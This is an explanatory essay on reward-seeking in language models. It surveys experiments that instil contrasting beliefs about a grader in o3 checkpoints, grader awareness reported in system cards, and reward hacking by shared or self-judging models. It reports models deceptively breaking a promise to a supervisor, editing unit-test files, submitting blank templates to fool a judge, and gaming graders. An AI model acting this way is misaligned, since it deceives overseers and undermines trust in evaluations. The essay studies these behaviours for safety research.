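Reward-seeking weakens a test that earlier looked decisive, in which a researcher alters a policy's internal representation of accuracy and checks whether its answer changes. The answer would change whether the policy acts on accuracy or seeks reward, because a reward-seeker uses that representation to predict the score. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to change what the policy believes about its grader.

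### When predicting the grader earns more

Suppose the grader gives one answer to each training prompt a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. On a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the prompts, the answer it rewards is inaccurate. A policy that always gives the accurate answer then earns $1-\varepsilon$ on average. A policy that predicts which answer the grader will reward, and is wrong on a fraction $\delta$ of the prompts, earns $1-\delta$, which is more whenever $\delta < \varepsilon$. For example, if the grader errs on 2% of prompts and the second policy mispredicts it on 1%, the second policy earns 0.99 on average, compared with 0.98 for the first.

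With a perfect grader, $\varepsilon$ is zero, so a policy that predicts the grader can't earn more reward than an accurate one. But its disadvantage shrinks as it learns to predict better, and the two earn the same once $\delta$ reaches zero.

Developers can correct a policy that favors a confident style by adding prompts for which the accurate answer is hesitant. No added prompt corrects a policy that reliably predicts its grader, because that policy earns at least as much reward as one that answers accurately, and more whenever the grader is wrong. Longer and more varied training may therefore remove ordinary proxies such as style but leave the policy predicting its grader.

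Training may still never produce a policy that tracks the grader. The policy answers before it receives the reward, so it can respond only to its own prediction of the reward. Reward also strengthens whichever computations led to a good answer, as with the rubbish-collecting robot, and these need not involve thinking about a grader. If a policy already chooses answers for their accuracy by the time it can predict a reliable grader, it would gain little extra reward by choosing them to match that prediction instead. Wentworth's hope for noisy human feedback rested on a similar point.

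### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research wanted to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks written as though some claim were true. The model then treats the claim as background knowledge, and the test prompt doesn't mention it. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may treat the statement as a possible trick and do what it predicts the evaluators want.

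Most of the tests concerned programming style, where neither option is more correct than the other. One was whether to build a Python list with a loop or with a *comprehension*, which does the same in one line. The others were whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to handle errors or let them stop the program.

Changing a single belief gives an ambiguous result. If a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing more of them, it may have inferred that users want them too. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference in an early experiment. After reading about a fictional EU regulation that favoured comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and wrote comprehensions for that reason.

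The documents therefore also describe an opposing authority that prefers the alternative. This authority is the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. EU law serves as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and the opposing authority $D$ prefers its alternative, $\neg f$, and a second copy learns the reverse. Each authority gets about 4,600 documents, with nearly equal numbers of tokens. The documents describe what the authorities prefer but not how AI models respond, because the model might simply imitate the responses described.

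If $R$ is the share of a copy's answers that have the feature $f$, the grader gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues replace each rate $R$ with its log-odds, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, because a rate close to 0 or 100% has little room to move.

A simplified model shows what the gap measures. Let the log-odds of writing $f$ be the sum of the model's own taste for it, $b$, a pull of strength $g$ toward the grader's preference and a pull of strength $d$ toward the opposing authority's. The gap is then

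$$(b + g - d) - (b - g + d) = 2(g - d).$$

The model's own preferences cancel out, so the gap measures only how much more influence the grader has than one particular rival. It can grow because the grader's influence rises or because the rival's falls.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points between the grader and users in how often it chose comprehensions. But on three other coding tests, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader, though less than the original model did. The method detected the right direction of change there, so changes in the gap are easier to trust than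 its absolute size.

### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 coding evaluations.

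Averaged over the evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other authorities grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, with an estimated probability of 1.000 for each increase. The gaps among those three authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but not on every evaluation. On one that combined coding with ethical dilemmas, the estimated probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown was only 0.17.

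In the simplified model, this pattern could also arise if every other authority lost influence by the same amount. That seems unlikely, because even early in training the checkpoints' written reasoning almost never mentioned the other authorities' preferences, so those mentions could hardly become rarer. Later checkpoints generally mentioned the grader's preferences more often.

Those mentions suggest another explanation, that later checkpoints were just better at remembering the documents while they worked. When Højmark and colleagues kept only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each rival. However, on ten of the evaluations this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers. The gap also grew among answers with similar amounts of reasoning. It's still possible that a model that has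 done more programming associates code more closely with graders than with users or executives. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but haven't done so.

When the preferences were stated in the prompt instead, both the early and late checkpoints shifted toward the grader, but the shift did not grow with training and in many comparisons it shrank. Højmark and colleagues consider prompting unreliable for comparing checkpoints, partly because it did not show the increase they expected and had found with the documents. This reasoning is somewhat circular, but their conclusion has some independent support. The late checkpoint reasoned more about being tested and was generally worse at following instructions in prompts, and either could hide an increase.

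### Honesty that depends on the grader

Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to a choice between honesty and finishing a task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

In the test, the model had to write code with a restricted tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool, so it could complete the task only by breaking its promise. The early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The late checkpoint did so 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. The belief about the grader changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 early in training and about 68 late in training. A second test, in which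 the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues chose as a striking example, the late checkpoint described its plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out. But it had broken the promise at about the same high rate before reading any of the documents, so they didn't make it less honest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. This is still worrying, because the model was honest when the grader preferred honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite, and dishonest when the grader's preference changed.

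### Grader awareness in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the company's tests of the model, includes cases in which the model reasoned about a grader that nobody had mentioned. These cases come from reinforcement learning tasks, most of which involved operating ordinary software on a computer. The prompts didn't reveal that the tasks were training, although there were hints, such as a bare machine with only one usable application.

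In one case, the user asked for a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed according to the computer's clock. Instead of asking the user what to do, the model speculated that the grader's clock might show an earlier date. Anthropic found such cases concerning because they implied that the model cared more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding. These cases occurred relatively early in training, and Anthropic saw no clear examples in the final model.

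A model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour, so Anthropic also examined the model's activations at 50 random tokens in each of tens of thousands of training episodes. A second network turned each activation into a short description, and a Claude-based classifier judged whether the description concerned a grader. In around 5% of episodes, the classifier found signs of grader awareness that appeared in neither the prompt nor the model's output. In 0.5% of episodes, the model seemed to be trying to game the grader, though some of these prompts did mention grading. Anthropic calls this evidence preliminary and doesn't trust the exact rates. The rates are also averages over training, so they may not describe the released model.

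Anthropic investigated grader awareness further in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5. A reader's comment under *Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, an online account of the o3 experiments, quotes many of the results. Grader awareness occurred mostly in coding environments whose graders were easy to exploit, and most of it seemed to be a passive belief that somebody would grade the work. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the card, reports grader awareness in about 24% of training episodes in those environments, with 6% actively exploitative. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, three behaviours that graders seemed to encourage decreased, and the model's reward fell. The effects were mostly on style and presentation, and no severe misbehaviour appeared.

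Awareness of a grader is therefore common enough to matter, but a model can notice its grader without trying to please it. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints both reasoned openly about graders in about 30% of transcripts, even though their sensitivity to beliefs about the grader differed greatly. Sometimes the effect on behaviour is obvious. The late checkpoint answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones.

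### What could go wrong with a perfect grader

Suppose the grader in the invented example never makes a mistake. In training, a policy whose goal is accuracy and a policy whose goal is approval both give accurate answers. After release, a user asks the medical question. The approval-seeking policy still gives the accurate answer if it predicts that somebody will check it. If it predicts that nobody will, or that the user will judge the answer by its tone and references, its goal does not favor the accurate answer.

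*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo's shorter post about the o3 experiments, warns that a reward-seeker could misbehave where grading is absent "or no longer has leverage". For example, a model that seeks approval only to avoid retraining would lose its reason to behave well if retraining became impossible. Ordinary safety tests might not reveal this, because a model that wants a good grade will try to do well on them. Punishing the bad behaviour they do reveal may only teach the model more about what graders want.

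A reward-seeker would not necessarily change its behaviour when grading stopped. It might keep its habits, or still assume that somebody would grade its work. Opus 4.8 sometimes assumed this during training even though the prompt didn't mention a grader.

An experiment on Opus 4.8 provides some evidence about how a model behaves when it no longer expects a test. In 200 simulated scenarios, Anthropic weakened the model's internal representations of being evaluated. Deception, cooperation with misuse and some other kinds of misbehaviour became moderately more common. But weakening unrelated representations also increased misbehaviour, though by less, and the intervention made the model's output worse in general, so at most part of the increase came from the model no longer expecting a test.

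### Weak graders and missing safety training

Reward-seeking might result from poor training rather than long training. A policy has little to gain from modeling a grader it can't exploit, and safety training might teach it to prioritize its users and developers.

The best evidence that weak graders contribute comes from two models that Redwood Research trained to write code. Their reward depended on passing unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues then measured how strongly each model favoured the grader's preference about comprehensions, averaged over the three rivals. The gap rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the trained one for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5.

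The documents never mentioned editing test files, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than that trick. But Højmark and colleagues compared it with the original model, not with one trained on the same problems with secure tests. The increase could come from the weak tests, from reinforcement learning in general or from both. Memory may also have contributed, since the trained gpt-oss-120b, when asked directly, recalled the grader's preferences correctly 98% of the time and the leadership's only 67%. Højmark and colleagues argue that such lapses reflect what a model cares about, because similar models could learn the forgotten preferences almost perfectly when the documents described no rival.

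The evidence on safety training is weaker. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues did not repeat the test on a version that did. The comment that quotes the Fable 5 card also points out that gpt-oss-120b had undergone safety training when it showed its 33-point gap. This suggests that safety training doesn't always remove reward-seeking, although the absolute size of a gap is less reliable than a change in it. Opus 4.8 reasoned openly about graders early in training but no longer did by the end. Later training may have removed the tendency, or only stopped the model from writing about it.

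Safety training can depend on graders, so a reward-seeker might learn only what the safety grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary support from their earlier work, in which training models not to scheme generalized significantly worse when the models were more aware of their graders.

### Whether a shared backbone makes the grader easier to predict

If the grader started as a copy of the policy, the policy might predict a score by considering how it would grade the answer. That would reduce $\delta$, the share of prompts on which it mispredicts the grader, so prediction would become worthwhile sooner. This is a hypothesis, because none of these experiments varied whether the grader and the policy shared a backbone. Redwood's graders were unit tests, which have no backbone, so a policy can become more reward-seeking without sharing one. A copy may also be hard to predict, since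 one model's judgments and completions can conflict, for example on whether olives are fruit.

A shared backbone could also have the opposite effect. If the grader and the policy have nearly the same concept of accuracy, a policy that acts on its own concept will rarely disagree with the grader, so it has little to gain from predicting the grader's judgments. Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one policy with equally accurate graders, some built from the policy's own checkpoint and some from unrelated models, and comparing the grader gaps.

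## Judge and policy in one set of weights: gains and shared errors

When one network is both judge and policy, as in DeepSeek-V4, the single-number argument no longer applies, because training the judge also changes the policy.

The earlier calculation with accuracy and style shows how this could help. If the backbone encodes style twice as strongly as accuracy, accuracy gets only a fifth of the influence on the policy's choices. Suppose the judge first trains on examples that separate accuracy from style, and this doubles the strength of its accuracy feature. If the policy has a separate copy of the backbone, that copy doesn't change. If the two share a backbone, the policy's accuracy feature doubles too, and accuracy's share of the influence rises from one fifth to one half, even if the policy's own prompts never separate accuracy from style. But if the judge's training favours confident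 answers, it would also strengthen the style feature for both judge and policy.

### One model as actor, judge and editor

In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a single Qwen2.5-7B model to translate planning problems, such as stacking blocks in a certain order, from English into a formal language. A separate program, the solver, then searches for a plan. As the actor, the model writes the translation. As the judge, it predicts whether the solver will succeed. As the editor, it uses the solver's error messages to repair a failed translation, up to five times. The three roles share about 95% of the weights, and each has a further 1.67% to itself.

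The actor's reward for a translation $y$ of a problem $x$ is

$$R = b(x,y) + 0.3\, s(x,y),$$

where $b$ is 1 if the solver finds a plan and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is the judge's score, between 0 and 1. The judge learns to predict $b$, so the solver's results anchor its scores.

The solver can't tell whether a translation is faithful to the English. The model could leave out a constraint or weaken the goal, and earn its reward for an easier problem. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the translations with reference versions that they never used in training. These are the averages over four kinds of planning problem:

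| Training | Solver finds a plan | Plan found and translation faithful | Unfaithful share of solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's reward only | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Without the judge | 44.1% | 29.4% | 33.3% |
| All three roles | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

With the judge, the policy became much more faithful, although nothing in training rewarded faithfulness directly. This is probably because the judge gave faithful translations higher scores. Its scores averaged 0.19 for translations that the solver couldn't solve, 0.48 for solved but unfaithful ones and 0.76 for solved and faithful ones. The judge had apparently acquired a concept of faithfulness without any labels for it, perhaps because the model had learned during pretraining what a careful translation looks like.

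This is encouraging for the shared-backbone argument, but a judge that fitted its training data perfectly would give both kinds of solved translation a score of 1. Scoring them differently seems to have protected the policy, but it was an error by the standard of the judge's own training, and longer training might remove it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights, because removing the judge removes both its scores and its influence on the backbone. A separate judge could have supplied the scores.

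### A theorem about shared parameters

Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why common weights should limit *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend. Let $J(\theta)$ be the actor's expected reward and $C(\theta)$ the expected share of correct translations. Near the current weights $\theta_0$, the vector

$$g = \nabla J(\theta_0) - a\,\nabla C(\theta_0), \qquad a > 0,$$

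is the part of the reward gradient that correctness doesn't explain. A small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights brings a hacking gain of $g \cdot \Delta\theta$.

When the actor, judge and editor are separate models, training can change any of the actor's $P$ weights without affecting the other two. The best step of length 1 points along $g$ and gains $\|g\|$. If the components of $g$ are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation $\sigma$, this gain averages about $\sigma\sqrt{P}$.

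For the shared model, the theorem counts only changes that leave the judge and the editor unaffected. If every change to the common weights affects at least one of them, only the actor's $h$ private weights remain, and the expected gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{h}$, regardless of the size of the whole model. Since the actor's private weights are 1.67% of the total, sharing reduces the bound by a factor of $\sqrt{1/0.0167}$, or about 7.7.

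The assumptions are strong. A large network may have many weight directions that barely affect the judge or the editor, and $k$ such directions would raise the bound to about $\sigma\sqrt{h+k}$. There is also no reason to expect the hacking gradient to be equally strong in every direction, so an effective hack could lie mostly in the actor's private weights.

The theorem's restriction to changes that leave the judge and editor unaffected is a bigger problem, because nothing in training enforces it. The training loss is the actor's loss plus 0.5 times the editor's and 0.3 times the judge's. A change that lowers the actor's loss by 1 and raises the judge's by 2 still lowers the total by 0.4, so training would favour it. If we count changes to all the shared weights, the bound returns to roughly $\sigma\sqrt{P}$. The theorem also leaves out the most worrying changes, which would make the model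 both write unfaithful translations and approve of them. The judge's loss penalizes that approval only when the solver fails.

The theorem also describes only one small step from a given set of weights, so it can't show that a policy faithful in training will stay faithful on new kinds of problems. The trained model solved 90% of problems in a logic benchmark and 48% in a trip-planning benchmark without training on either, but those scores measure ability, not which of several goals the policy had learned.

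*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives another reason for doubt, from a study of sharing weights across prompts. It compares a policy that uses one set of weights for every prompt with a set of identical networks that each handle a single prompt. When a shortcut to the reward worked on only 1 in 64 prompts, sharing weights lowered the odds of the shortcut by a factor of about 2.7 compared with the separate networks. When the shortcut worked on every prompt, sharing raised the odds by a factor of about 8. If roles behave like prompts in this respect, sharing weights with a judge would suppress the hacks that the judge's training penalizes and strengthen those that it tolerates.

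### Why the separate models scored zero

The experiment that seems to support the theorem used Mystery BlocksWorld, a set of block-stacking problems with the objects and actions renamed so that familiar words don't help. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the solver found a plan:

| Configuration | Solver finds a plan |
|---|---|
| Actor, judge and editor in one model | 71.0% |
| Editor and judge | 31.5% |
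| Actor and judge | 20.5% |
| Actor and editor | 0.0% |
| Actor only | 0.0% |
| Actor, judge and editor as three separate 7B models | 0.0% |

They interpret the last result as consistent with the theorem, because separate models give the actor more freedom to hack. But successfully hacking the solver would raise this number, since it counts every solved problem, faithful or not. A score of zero means the separate actor didn't even learn to satisfy the solver.

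More likely, its training never got started. If every translation fails, $b$ is always 0, and the only differences in reward come from a judge that has seen only failures. In the shared model, the actor can also use whatever the backbone learns from judging and editing. The actor trained alone also scored zero, which fits this explanation.

The zeros may also depend on details of the set-up. Zhang and colleagues report elsewhere that a version without the judge produced faithful solutions to 13% of the same problems, but here the actor and editor solved none without it. A real test of the theorem would need separate models that learn the task about as well as the shared one, and would compare how many of the solved translations are unfaithful in each case.

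### Letting the reward model see the policy's hidden states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes R2M, a looser connection. The reward model and the policy keep separate weights, but the reward model also receives the policy's hidden states. The idea came from observing that, in the policy's deeper layers, two answers that people had both preferred or both rejected tended to have more similar hidden states than a preferred answer and a rejected one. The policy therefore already represents something close to what the reward model has to measure.

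In R2M, an attention layer uses the reward model's final hidden state to pick out relevant information from the policy's hidden states for the same answer. The scoring head then scores a mixture of the two, which relies more on the policy's states as training goes on. After each policy update, R2M makes new comparisons without new human labels by pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. It trains only the attention layer and the scoring head on these comparisons, with an extra loss that spreads the scores apart.

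With a Llama-3-8B policy, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, from 28.4% to 34.5%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered it to 25.4%, so the policy's states did contribute. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference data also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%. This is surprising because the new comparisons came from the system's own scores, so errors in those scores could have reinforced themselves.

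With the same Llama-based reward model, a Qwen2.5-3B policy gained 2.9 points, compared with 6.1 for the Llama policy. Being from the same family as the reward model may have helped the Llama policy, but it was also more than twice as large as the Qwen policy.

R2M passes information from the policy to the reward model, but inheritance requires the opposite direction. The policy still learns only from scores, which R2M may make more accurate, and it gets no more direct access to the reward model's concepts. The chat and summarization tests don't show whether the policy's goal changed.

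### A model that grades its own answers

In self-rewarding training, a language model judges its own answers and learns from those judgments. Yuan and colleagues described such a method in 2024, and later work extended it to reinforcement learning without reference answers. These methods have no external check like the solver.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that a model trained on its own judgments can come to accept more of its answers without getting more of them right. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems, judged them without seeing the correct answers, and was trained with DPO to prefer those it had accepted. It then repeated the process. The answers had to follow a format that suppressed reasoning, which kept the policy's accuracy low. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while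 accuracy stayed at about 20%.

The judge could have become more lenient, or the wrong answers more convincing. To find out which, Zhou froze the original judge and showed it wrong answers from before and after the first round of training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the answers had become more convincing. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap between the pass rate and accuracy stopped growing.

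A simple identity shows when this problem can be severe. If the policy's accuracy is $c$, the judge accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers and it rejects a share $m$ of correct ones, then

$$\text{pass rate} - c = (1-c)f - cm \le 1-c.$$

When a policy answers 20% of questions correctly, its judge can overstate its accuracy by up to 80 percentage points. The overstatement was only about 9 points when the policy could reason before answering and began with 84% accuracy. A capable policy therefore has little room to exploit its judge's errors on easy questions, but developers most want to train it on questions it often gets wrong.

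The judge could have detected these errors. Qwen3-4B got 93% of the problems right when it solved them without seeing the policy's answer. But when Zhou showed it the policy's answer and told it to recompute the solution, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2%. So a judge can fail to use knowledge it has, just as a policy can have a concept without acting on it.

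Using the judge's independent solutions to decide the reward prevented the inflation. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But even with a reliable judge of the same origin, the policy's accuracy stayed almost flat over two rounds of training, probably because the answer format still kept the policy from reasoning.

### Whether common weights cause the common errors

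Zhou also showed the policy's wrong answers to judges that had played no part in its training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |

All five judges accepted more wrong answers after training, so the policy hadn't only found a weakness specific to its own weights. The increase was 20 to 26 points for the Qwen judges, 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama. This could mean that judges related to the policy are easier to fool, but Gemma accepted so many wrong answers before training that it had less room for an increase.

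Another run trained a Qwen policy against a Llama judge. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy ended at 40 points, compared with 74 for the policy's own Qwen judge. Much of this difference existed before training because the Llama judge was stricter. Its acceptance rates imply a gap of about 33 points on the untrained policy's answers, compared with 51 for the Qwen judge. Training therefore widened the gap by roughly 7 points with the Llama judge and 23 with the Qwen judge.

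This is the best hint in Zhou's results that a judge from the policy's own model is easier to exploit, but the estimate is rough. The 40-point figure comes from 128 questions and had a standard deviation of 9 points across three runs.

Combining judges from different families helped less than one might hope, because they tended to accept the same wrong answers. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If their errors were independent, all three would accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time, but the actual figure is

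$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1^3) \approx 36.5\%.$$

In Zhou's experiment, training a policy to satisfy judges from all three families raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. This would happen if the policy learned to write only plausible wrong answers. The policy also fooled a fourth judge that had no role in the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Similar pretraining text could explain why models from different companies make the same errors, but some mistakes may convince any judge that doesn't check the work.

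Other apparent cases of a model exploiting itself also have explanations that don't depend on shared weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 revised college application essays over five rounds, using scores and comments from another instance of GPT-3.5. No weights changed. The judge's scores rose well above those of human graders, whose scores fell in the last round. Pan and colleagues suggest that both instances exploited the same shortcuts because they were the same model.

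But a third instance of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the earlier rounds, gave scores similar to those of the human graders. The gap between the judge and the human graders also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. The weights were the same throughout, so shared weights can't be the whole explanation. The shared conversation history seems to have been essential. Pan and colleagues didn't test a judge from a different model.

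A judge may also favour text written by its own model, a bias called self-preference. When Pan and colleagues reviewed the evidence for this in chat models, it was limited. More recently, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that strong reward models are biased toward the styles of particular models, in addition to known problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence.

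Self-preference matters less in reward training than in a contest between models. The policy writes all the answers in a group, so if the judge gives each one the same bonus, subtracting the group's average removes it. The bias affects training only if some answers fit the judge's preferred style better than others, in which case training would push the policy further toward that style.

A policy can also exploit a judge that is unrelated to it. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri et al., 2026) trained a Qwen2.5 14B policy to propose research ideas. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, compared each idea with the abstract of a real paper on the same question. The policy learned to submit a blank template reading "... your answer here ..." where the idea should have been. The judge filled in the missing idea itself, scored it as a match for the abstract and gave full reward. The average reward rose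 from near zero to about 1 within a few passes through the training data. Salimi and colleagues discovered the reason by reading samples that had earned full reward.

This hack worked because the judge could generate text and had the abstract, not because it had anything in common with the policy. The hack also complicates Zhou's remedy, since a judge that writes its own answer has to keep that answer separate from the policy's. Salimi and colleagues replaced the judge with a panel of three gpt-oss-120b instances, two of which debated before the third decided. On 177 ideas labelled by experts, the panel never rewarded a bad idea, but it recognized only 30% of the good ones.

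### The closest direct comparison

There seems to be no published experiment that varies only whether the reward model and the policy come from the same pretrained model and then tests which goal the policy has learned. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes the closest comparison, although it measures performance rather than goals. It trained the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, separately with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

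The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. It generally reached about 60 with reward models that started from a matching checkpoint and had suitable training prompts, even when those reward models differed a good deal in accuracy. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the policy, including some that scored highest on the reward-model benchmark. A weaker KL penalty didn't remove the difference.

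Despite these failures, high-scoring reward models were still useful for judging this policy. In a separate test, 113 reward models each scored 16 answers that Tulu 3 8B SFT had written and picked the highest-scoring one. Reward models that did better on the benchmark generally picked better answers, with a correlation of 0.87. One possible explanation for the failures is that reinforcement learning moves the policy toward answers it rarely wrote before, and that a reward model from a matching checkpoint stays reliable on those answers for longer. *RewardBench 2* didn't test this explanation.

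Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, but later training still produced the mismatch. Similarly, Kim and Choi found that a judge's hidden preferences passed to a policy when the two shared a starting model, but not detectably when one of them came from a larger model in the same family.

A close relationship isn't always necessary for good performance either, since Dou and colleagues' POLAR reward models improved policies from other developers.
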